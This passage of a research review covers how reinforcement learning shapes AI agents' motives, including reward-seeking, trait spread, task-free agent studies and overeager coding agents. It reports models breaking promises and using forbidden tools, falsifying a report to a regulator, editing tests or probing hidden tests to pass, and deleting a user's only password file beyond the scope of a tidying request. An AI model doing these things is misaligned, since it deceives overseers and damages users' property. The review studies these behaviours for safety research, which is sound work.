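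The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences by training it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been a poor test, since a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect that someone was testing it. In one set of documents, OpenAI's graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users favour ordinary loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

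The documents must say that the grader and users have conflicting preferences. If they mentioned only the grader, a model that wanted to help users might infer that users liked comprehensions too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began using comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is a difference between the two copies:

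$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f, \text{ users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f, \text{ grader doesn't})$$

$R$ is the share of a copy's programs that have feature $f$. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users instead, and near zero for one that followed neither. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that changes in very common or very rare features would still show up.

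They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that version's training rather than the method, and note that gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before they trained it.

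### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. This run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint with different invented beliefs and tested the copies' coding style on 14 sets of tasks.

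Averaged over all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the EU. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. This is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, which should have widened every gap. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and a task about promises, but results were mixed on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

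In the promise task, an agent had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
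|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken promise as a serious failure. After reasoning that the grader runs tests, it made the promise and broke it. The difference also grew on a second task, in which the agent could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator.

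Before the late checkpoint saw any of these documents, it already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, so learning that the grader wanted finished tasks didn't make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. If an earlier evaluation had found honest answers throughout, it might have shown only that the model expected to be graded on honesty.

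Training that rewards cheating also makes models more responsive to what they believe the grader wants. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that accepted any solution that passed the tests, and the model had learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15 after similar training. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so both models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

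Evidence from inside a network supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The drop in reward suggests that the model was using this representation, although steering can also damage a model's work in other ways.

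These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning builds only blind habits. But all the evidence about changes during o3's training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents also produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs. And as OpenAI notes in its account of the study, a reward-seeking model may value the grader's approval as an end in itself or seek it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. The experiment does not distinguish between these motives.

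Researchers could apply the method directly to persistence by writing documents in which graders favour the first answer but users want the agent to keep trying. After training on these documents, an agent that persists out of habit would carry on, while a reward-seeker would stop sooner. Researchers would also need a second copy trained on the reverse, because something else in the documents could otherwise explain a change in behaviour.

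### Why did the effect not appear in Olmo?

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

The amount and kind of training may explain the difference. *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a guide to Olmo's training, reports around 100,000 prompts in four domains. OpenAI probably trained o3 for much longer, and may have used more tasks where a model could score higher by working out what the tests checked. A model gains little from thinking about the grader if the grader rewards only real solutions.

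In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a small Olmo model learned to exploit its rewards and then sometimes misbehaved on unrelated tests. This is compatible with vigji's result because the model was trained differently from the public Olmo 3 checkpoints. The experiments suggest that the tasks and graders matter more than some fixed property of Olmo.

Ordinary reinforcement learning affects how Olmo talks about tests. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* compares two versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of this training, and finds that the later version mentions roughly twice as often that it may be in a test. Earlier in training, imitation of example answers had raised this awareness, and training on pairs of better and worse answers had then almost removed it. Noticing a test is a precondition for reward-seeking,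 but a model can notice a test and still answer honestly.

The null result might also reflect a weakness in the method. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. They also found a gap of only 2 points in the original Kimi K2.5, so Olmo may not be unusual. Meinke's claim that models have "pretty convergently" become reward-seeking therefore looks too strong, at least by this measure.

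The best follow-up would be to train Olmo further on tasks with flawed graders and repeat the test at several stages with the same documents. If the gap appeared, the training tasks would be the likely cause. If Olmo learned to cheat but still showed no gap, either it would have learned a narrower habit than gpt-oss-120b did, or the documents would have failed to change its beliefs.

### Which traits spread during training?

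Training also reinforces behaviour that merely accompanies success. Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts at the date problem include an apology for the bug. Six of these are persistent, and 5 of the 8 succeed. Apologising did not contribute to those successes, but its average value is +0.125, so the same training step raises the share of attempts that include an apology from 50% to 52.5%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such changes with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The average beak in a population of birds can grow because large-beaked birds leave more offspring, or because offspring have larger beaks than their parents. For a training step, the equation becomes

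$$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s) + \mathbb{E}[w \, \Delta s]$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an attempt shows a trait, $\bar{s}$ is its average over the attempts the model is likely to make, and $w$ is the factor by which training changes an attempt's probability. The first term, *selection*, is positive if attempts with the trait become more likely. The second term, *transmission*, covers changes in the trait when the text of the attempt stays the same.

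Transmission is zero in the example because whether the agent persisted is visible in the text. Selection is 0.05, the rise from 50% to 55%. Transmission matters for traits inside the network, because new weights can produce different activations for the same text.

To test the equation on such internal traits, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems while keeping its internal response to any given text fixed, so that only selection could operate. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it later became stronger or weaker. The size and course of the change varied, and many features levelled off while the model's answers were still improving. These findings are more informative than the equation's good fit to the data, since the equation holds by definition if its terms are measured correctly.

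Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to separate and measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change the pressure behind an unwanted trait instead of only penalising the behaviour. The researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several forms of reinforcement learning.

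*Physics of RL*, which analyses an earlier mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a training run has 1,000 groups of attempts. If they all concern one kind of task, all 1,000 can reinforce both a trick for that task and a general strategy of seeking reward. If the groups are split equally among 100 kinds of tasks, only 10 can reinforce each trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce the general strategy. In the mathematical model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare before training, though the rarer it is, the more variety is needed.

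Reinforcement amplifies behavior a model already shows, so the result depends on how common that behavior is at the start. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* also explores this "rich-get-richer" effect. In the earlier example, persistence grew from 50% to 89% in ten steps. If it had started at 1%, the same ten steps would have raised it to only about 6%. At that starting rate, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained no persistent attempt to reinforce.

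Varied training should strengthen persistence as well as reward-seeking, because both are useful across many tasks. Persistence helps with repairing programs, searching the web and proving theorems. Thinking about the grader has an extra advantage when graders reward different things that the tasks don't mention, or when they accept bad work. For example, if one grader scores short answers higher and another scores long ones higher, persistence won't help the model choose which to write.

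### Can developers choose what to reinforce?

OpenAI has tried to use this kind of spread. In 2026 it trained models on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and reported improvements on many other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien tried to replicate this with public models in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), because OpenAI hadn't released its training data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 attempts in all.

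The model improved in subject areas that training hadn't covered and on separate alignment tests. It was also more robust to prompts that gave it a harmful persona. This last result is expected if the model learned a disposition that carries over to different prompts. If the prompt alone determined behaviour, training should not have changed how the model responded to the persona.

The same recipe had much weaker effects on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for these models, and that the models had less room to improve. The second explanation fits how reinforcement learning works, because training can't favor more truthful attempts when all the attempts are equally truthful.

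A model that scores higher on truthfulness may have a disposition to tell the truth, or it may expect the grader to check. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) points out that rewarding a behaviour strengthens whatever motivation produced it, so identical truthful answers could strengthen either motivation. Højmark and colleagues have the same worry about alignment training in general. Applying their contrasting documents to GPT-OSS-20B before and after the trait training would show whether its truthfulness depends on what it thinks graders want.

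Developers can try to influence which motivation training reinforces. In *inoculation prompting*, they state in the training prompt that a shortcut is acceptable. A model that takes the shortcut is then following an instruction, so developers hope that training will strengthen obedience rather than a tendency to cheat. Puria warns that training may still strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to settings that resemble those used in training. Either way, the prompt's effect lasts after the prompt is removed, because it helps determine which disposition the reward reinforces.

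### A model that scored itself

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model from Alibaba, using rewards the model gave its own answers. The model answered 2,400 prompts, many of them about itself, and graded each answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria.

Zhong ran the experiment 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but every run ended up somewhat different. Some versions claimed to have human feelings, one style resembled a Party loyalist's, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One version praised its answer within the answer, calling it "complete and well-structured" and worth full marks. Many also claimed to be conscious, but a good number of these answered yes to almost any question.

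Half the runs used a question that invited the model to shape itself, and half simply asked for a grade. The wording of the question can't explain the differences among 30 runs that used the same one. Small accidents in the early answers probably mattered more. If an unusual phrase happened to get a high score, it became more common. Because the same weights produced both answers and scores, the model's grading could change too.

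Zhong calls this a toy project, and it measured personas rather than work on long tasks. Still, it is a useful counterexample to the idea that a model trained on reward must end up with one obvious goal. Getting a high score would have been an easy goal to pursue, since the model could have given itself a 9 every time. But the training directly rewarded the scoring reply only for naming a valid number, whether or not it was high.

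### Different models in the same harness

Released models also differ in how often they cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

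The harness was the same, so it can't explain the difference, though the tasks may not have been identical. Reinforcement learning may be partly responsible, given how it changed gpt-oss-120b, but comparing released models can't isolate its effect.

A model that rarely cheats may still be seeking reward. In Meinke's table, one model refrains from faking test results only because it expects a grader to notice. In an evaluation like METR's, that model might look as honest as one that never thinks about graders. The rates measure what the agents did, and we need the method of Højmark and colleagues to find out whether beliefs about a grader caused it.

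### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that animals can pursue a reward harder without enjoying it more. He separates *wanting*, the pull of a reward or a sign of it, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can measure liking without making the rat work for the reward. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve beside a bowl of food, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. The opposite happens in addiction, where people may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before.

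Reinforcement learning can make a model pursue something without any sign that it enjoys the result. Some researchers already speak of models' "motivations" in this limited sense. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses the word for features in the network that influence many kinds of behaviour, and makes no claim about whether the model feels desire.

But the habit in the 16 attempts is a poor match even for wanting. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a squirt of unpleasantly salty water followed the appearance of a metal lever, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed towards it, before they had tasted salt in their new state. Their wanting drew on both an old memory and a new need. The persistent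 agent has no comparable need that could suddenly make an avoided action attractive. Its trained habit stays the same until further training changes the weights, although a new prompt can override it.

Reward-seeking is more flexible. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, without first getting rewards for being honest. That resembles the rats' sudden change, but the cause was a new belief about the grader rather than a new deficit. Berridge distinguishes wanting from ordinary desire, which depends on expecting a reward, since an addict can feel drawn to a drug while expecting no pleasure from it. A model that acts on its reasoning about a grader is closer to someone with an ordinary desire. A better parallel to wanting would be a model that kept seeking a grader's approval after concluding that nothing was grading it.

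The comparison is weakest for liking. A model has no facial expressions to observe, and training affects what it writes about enjoyment, as the varied claims of Zhong's models illustrate. A rat can also taste the sugar and react to it, but a training score normally arrives after the model has finished its attempt, and it only changes the weights. The score's closest counterpart in the rat may be the strengthening of connections between brain cells, which the rat can't taste.

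## What do agents do when nobody gives them a task?

When an agent takes an unexpected step during a task, it is hard to tell whether the step was part of the task or the agent's own idea. Some researchers have therefore run agents without a task. They still have to supply a prompt, because a model writes nothing until the harness sends it some text. Even "Do what you want" is an instruction, and the rest of the prompt may suggest particular goals.

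### Ten cycles with a notebook

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. The agents could store notes in a small database and message a human operator, who gave short replies and didn't start conversations. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a private note to itself, and the harness immediately called it again with the whole history.

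All 18 agents kept busy, and Szeider sorts their behavior into three patterns. Seven agents set themselves projects. In one run, OpenAI's o3 began with how ants find food, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent, worked out when it would be stable, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the code by hand and found four bugs.

Four agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes first and called the failed prediction a "fascinating result". The other seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 went from the ship of Theseus to theories of consciousness, and ended by reflecting that its conversation with a mortal operator could not last forever.

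| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.2 |

Three of the six models did the same kind of thing in every run. If the 18 labels were shuffled at random among the runs, three or more models would be this consistent only about 1% of the time, so the pattern seems to depend on the model. The labels are somewhat subjective, though. Szeider counts one Grok run as a project even though the agent built a simulation of emotions with "philosophical undertones".

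The three runs of each model are also less independent than they look. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs should be nearly the same. These runs used temperatures between 0.0 and 0.2, so Opus's three philosophical runs may be closer to one run repeated than to three independent samples. Surprisingly, Grok ran at 0.0 and still produced one run of each kind. Each cycle builds on the one before, so a small early difference, perhaps in the operator's reply, can change the rest of the run. Twenty runs per model at a higher temperature would give a much better idea of how firm these preferences are.

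The constant activity is easier to explain, because the system prompt contains instructions to explore and a model that follows instructions will do so. The prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", states that it "must proactively choose what to explore", and ends with "Enjoy!" It also describes the agent's cycles, memory and operator in some detail. The agent had no files to open and no world to act in, so the most obvious subject to write about was itself.

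The prompt can't explain why GPT-5 made projects and Opus wrote philosophy, because both got the same text. Szeider attributes such differences to training data and architecture. The operator may have amplified them. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus sent about eight messages per run, while o3 sent fewer than one, so some agents received much more human input than others. In one run, for example, Opus turned from philosophical analogies towards scientific theories when the operator questioned a comparison it had made with Gödel's theorems.

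### Reading everything and producing nothing

An agent can be active without showing initiative. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models a folder of invented records from a public service, such as a city's budget round or a hospital's staffing plan. The folders contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision. In one prompt, they wrote only "Do what you want." In another, they told the agent that it had no assigned task, and in a third they asked it to explore and decide what to do. The agent had up to 50 turns and could end the run at any time.

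The agents opened the records in 97% of these runs, but produced something or set themselves a task in only 19%. In four runs out of five, they wrote no files and continued until the turn or time limit, often rereading the same files. The loop kept calling the model, so the model had to act on every turn, and opening a file is harmless.

In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. The harness gave it no way to ask for one, so some of this inactivity may have been an attempt to request a task. When the prompt instead asked for a short summary of the files, 86% of runs produced something, although only half of them read the records first.

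Naming a task in the prompt makes a very large difference. Among prompts that don't name one, the choice of model matters more. The share of runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 32%. However, over half of Apertus's runs wrote only boilerplate.

Kozachek and Srivastava also reworded the prompts for two of the models, which changed how often the models acted but hardly affected what kind of thing they did. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of producing files ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the wording and the folder, but none of its files contained anything specific about the records. Qwen2.5 7B wrote fewer files, and the ones it wrote agreed with the records.

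A vague request, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", made little difference to nine of the models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in this test, worked on some of the unfinished work in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it left a file that contradicted the records. Newer models may take more initiative, but Sonnet 4.5 was also the only model run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so the harness could have contributed.

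### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put a stronger model in a more interesting environment. They connected Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island and named the agent Eko. The island has raised platforms, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko reads a list of every object's position, size and colour instead of seeing pictures, and types commands to move, jump, stop, pick up, place or throw. If the rock lands hard enough, new cubes appear, but nobody tells the agent this.

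Each run lasted 30 hours. Every hour, the harness cleared the conversation and returned the island to its starting state. A folder that survived these resets held one memory file for events, another for facts and techniques, and any notes and programs the agent had written.

Each session opened with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent ended its turn, the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers added the hourly resets because in longer sessions the agent grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops.

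The 13 runs started identically, but the agents soon began doing different things. Eight agents climbed the Spire, one of them in its second hour and another only in its thirtieth. Four built a column of at least ten cubes. Others hung the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop or bowled at cubes with the rock.

Agent 9 spent most of an hour spelling its name. Later it tested whether a cube flies higher when thrown mid-jump. In the second half of its run, it laid out a different pattern every hour, including several constellations. Agent 12 never stepped onto a platform and drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents also rested, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

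*Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes a run in which the agent lost the ring, the rock and a cube in the sea. It built a memorial out of four blocks, walked to each of its corners, and stood in the middle until the session ended.

### Is it play?

Scholars have long argued about what play is. In 1938, the historian Johan Huizinga described it as an activity that brings no material gain and has its own boundaries and rules, which players accept freely. Roger Caillois added that some play is make-believe, in which the player enters a world they know is imaginary. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but hits it with a club instead.

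Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, needed criteria for identifying play in animals, which can't explain what they are doing. By his criteria, play does not fully serve a practical function at the time, and it is spontaneous or done for its own sake. It differs in form or timing from the serious version of the behaviour, and the animal repeats it, but not rigidly. It occurs when the animal is fed, healthy and safe.

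That last condition is hard to reconcile with Hull's drive theory, because it means that animals play most when they have the fewest unmet needs. But Wright notes that rats are especially fond of rough-and-tumble play after a period of isolation, as we would expect if they had a need for play that grows when unmet.

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signatures of play that they drew from this literature, and found all of them.

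- **Self-made rules.** Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set out to circle it by hopping from one cube to the next without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** The same agent began with a simple game of throw and catch, then kept returning to it with new heights, timing rules and more objects.
- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, when the real time was 16:00, stood at the four as the hour hand.
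- **Activity for its own sake.** Agents pursued goals that led to nothing further, and dropped or changed them easily.

The best example of the last signature is agent 10's juggling record. The agent wrote a program to juggle two cubes, which reported 50 rounds without a drop. The agent noticed that the 50 rounds had taken 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The program had been grabbing the cubes just after letting go of them. Nobody would have known or cared if the record had stood, but the agent cancelled it and tried again under stricter rules.

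This looks like playing for the sake of the game, but it also looks like a coding assistant's learned suspicion of tests that pass too quickly, a habit that training would reward for practical reasons. The behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Cloos and colleagues make a claim only about behaviour, and leave open both the mechanism and whether the agent enjoys anything.

The harness also helps produce some of the signatures. The island reset every hour, erasing anything the agent had built, but its diary still listed what it had done. Agent 12 began its sessions by checking this list and choosing a shape that wasn't on it. Without the diary, it might have drawn the same anchor every session. Something similar happened in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), where an agent that invented its own tasks sometimes didn't record that it had finished one, then set itself the same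 task in the next run.

Other text on the island also contains hints. Some platforms have names that suggest climbing, such as "SteppingStone" and "Summit". The template for the memory file includes instructions to mark beliefs as verified or as hypotheses, and to note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. An agent that reads these instructions every hour has a good reason to run experiments, whether or not it is curious.

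### What the agents learned, and what they got wrong

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 newcomers, identical except that their memory files were blank. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five cubes, and the best built 16. Only two newcomers built more than two, because twelve cubes are only enough for two towers and most newcomers didn't discover that the rock makes more cubes. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers, and more of them threw a cube onto it from the ground.

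The weights hadn't changed, so the advantage had to come from the notes. To confirm this, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's memory and ran both versions five times on each task. Without its notes on the rock, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, but did as well as before on the other tasks.

After Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing in mid-jump, its time to land a cube on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The researchers hadn't known that throwing in mid-jump was possible. An AI model had added the line that allowed it while writing the simulator's code for them.

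Experience didn't help with building a single tall tower. Two experienced agents got no higher than four cubes, worse than any newcomer. One agent with poor results had written in its memory that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this mistaken note significantly improved its towers.

The notes may matter just as much for what agents do in their free time. Early on, agent 12 recorded as a verified fact that jumping barely lifts it off the ground, and added the advice "Climbing is a dead end." It never climbed anything, and drew pictures for most of its run. Agent 9, which had worked out how to jump onto platforms, built and threw things all over the island. The error in agent 12's notes could explain much of this difference, though an observer might attribute it to temperament.

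Cloos and colleagues tested their memory edits only on set tasks. An interesting follow-up would be to delete agent 12's mistake from its memory, leave the agent alone again with no task, and see whether it starts to climb. If it did, run-time text that no human wrote would be shaping the agent's initiative.

### Persona or model?

Wright quotes Cloos as saying that the team wanted as few constraints as possible. But every agent in the main experiment also read a persona file that included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and described the agent as loving to explore and learn new things. The system prompt included an instruction to embody this persona. These prompts are the simplest explanation for any curiosity the agents showed.

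Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without the persona file and with the system prompt cut to a note about the workspace and how to reach the island. They also kept the full persona and changed the model.

| Model and harness | Runs | Persona file | Recorded activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 13 | Yes | Wide range |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 5 | No | No clear difference in range |
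| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 5 | Yes | Much narrower; one agent recorded building a tower |
| Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code | 5 | Yes | Much narrower; no agent recorded a pattern on the ground |

Only one of the ten agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or Kimi reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time tidying their files and resting.

Eko's activities don't seem to have come from the persona text. The Opus agents did as wide a range of things without it, and giving it to GPT-5.5 and Kimi did not make them behave more like Opus. The difference probably comes from dispositions that the models acquired in training. If Anthropic has already trained Claude to behave like a curious character, instructions to be curious add little.

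A comparison of Anthropic's models also supports this. Claude Opus 5 read transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 without seeing the models' names, and scored every playful episode it found in the first ten hours. Opus 4.7's total on each of the four signatures was about five times Haiku's, and Sonnet's was in between.

These totals mix disposition with skill. The judge counted only activity with an observable result on the island and added up the scores from all the episodes, so an agent that wanted to go bowling but couldn't set up the pins would score lower than one that could. To separate the two, one could first measure what each model can do, as with goal-directedness scores. If Haiku can build a tower when asked but never builds one in its free time, it lacks the inclination, not the ability.

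The comparison with GPT-5.5 and Kimi has a different weakness. Each model ran in its own developer's coding assistant with that assistant's default instructions, so changing the model also changed the harness. The list of activities may also favour Claude, because the researchers based it on recorded runs of Eko and then looked for the same activities in each agent's notes. GPT-5.5's memory files grew more slowly, so they may omit some of what it did.

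Five runs are also too few to show a moderate effect of the persona. Suppose half of the agents with the persona bowl, and removing the persona cuts this to a quarter. There would still be about a 76% chance that at least one of five agents without the persona bowls, so the range of activities would usually look the same. The persona might well change how often or how eagerly agents do things without changing what they do.

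Some encouragement remained even without the persona, because the memory templates stayed in the folder and every condition included the message asking the agent not to stop. We therefore learn more from the experiment about what Opus does when it has to do something than about whether it would start anything if it were free to do nothing. To test the latter, the researchers could let the agent end its turn, wait an hour, and send only the word "Begin".

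None of these studies gives much evidence of a drive. Boredom would be the best candidate, since it grows when nothing new happens and pushes people to find something else to do. But Eko became less active in long sessions, when boredom should have made it more active. A better test would copy the experiments on isolated rats. Researchers could keep an agent on a bare patch of ground for half an hour, then let it reach the cubes. If the agent had a need for novelty, it should then be more active than one that had been free to use the cubes all along.

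### Agents that start on a schedule

Outside the laboratory, people increasingly use agents that act without a new request. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots" to its safety report on the model GPT-6 Astra. The appendix describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything", powered by that model.

An always-on agent needs something that keeps calling the model, such as a clock, an incoming email or the end of the previous call. For example, a timer might call the model at seven in the morning, with a standing instruction to check its owner's plans for the day. If the agent then messages her to warn that her flight is late, the message may look like spontaneous concern, even though it resulted from the timer and the instruction.

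In that example the harness fully explains why the agent acted at seven, because no model would have acted without the timer. Training explains more of what happened next, such as why the agent told the owner about the delay but not about a small change of gate. To measure initiative in an agent like this, one could run it on days when nothing has changed. Some agents would report that there was nothing to do, while others might start reorganising the owner's calendar.

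A drive would become a plausible explanation if the agent could schedule its own wake-ups. If it chose to wake sooner when work was unfinished and later when everything was done, it would be responding to a deficit. One would still have to check that its instructions didn't tell it to do this.

### Agents that do more than the user asked

Agents also take unrequested steps during ordinary tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains obvious rubbish and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding agents in the example deleted that file.

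This is a weaker form of initiative than Eko's, because the agent has interpreted "tidy" more broadly than the user intended rather than adopted a new goal. It matters more in practice, though, because the user may lose something valuable while the task appears to have gone well.

Qu and colleagues ran 500 such scenarios, all with harmless requests, and counted the runs in which an agent acted outside its permitted scope. Three models ran in all four harnesses.

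| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. OpenHands agents also completed slightly more of their tasks than the others, so their lower rate wasn't the result of doing less work. But it doesn't show that the model was less inclined to overstep, since pausing for permission can stop an unwanted action that the model would still attempt.

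The model also mattered, but not consistently. Sonnet 4.6 was the most overeager of the three models in Claude Code and the least overeager in Codex CLI. So a model's initiative seems to depend on the harness it runs in, and a harness doesn't raise or lower every model's initiative equally.

Instructions also affect how often agents overreach. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed only the passage that spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code, Sonnet's rate of overreach rose from 3.9% to 15.8%, and GLM's from 0% to 17.1%. The effect on GLM was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where the scenarios also varied in several other ways. These agents used the stated limits, and some of their overreach came from having to guess what the user would permit.

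*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, and the rate varied by a factor of up to 11.9 between combinations of agent and model. Its method directs more runs to the scenarios that trigger this behaviour most often, so 19.5% is probably higher than the rate in everyday work.

Developers also report large differences between models. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, while Astra never did. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

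Training is the most likely reason for the gap between Sol and Astra, but we can't tell from OpenAI's figures what Astra learned. It may have learned to respect limits or, like the late version of o3, to do what it expects a grader to reward.

Training could also have created the problem, if graders gave full marks to agents that ignored limits nobody checked. This would explain why agents overreach on easy tasks such as tidying a folder, where nothing has gone wrong and the agent has no obvious deficit to remove.

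Something like a drive might contribute to overreach on the impossible tasks, perhaps the internal state resembling desperation that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to cheat. Researchers could test this by making a task fail once, three times or ten times while keeping the stated limits the same. If agents crossed the limits more often after more failures, and suppressing the internal state prevented that increase, the unmet goal would be causing them to exceed what the user had allowed.

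## Do agents explore as curious animals do?

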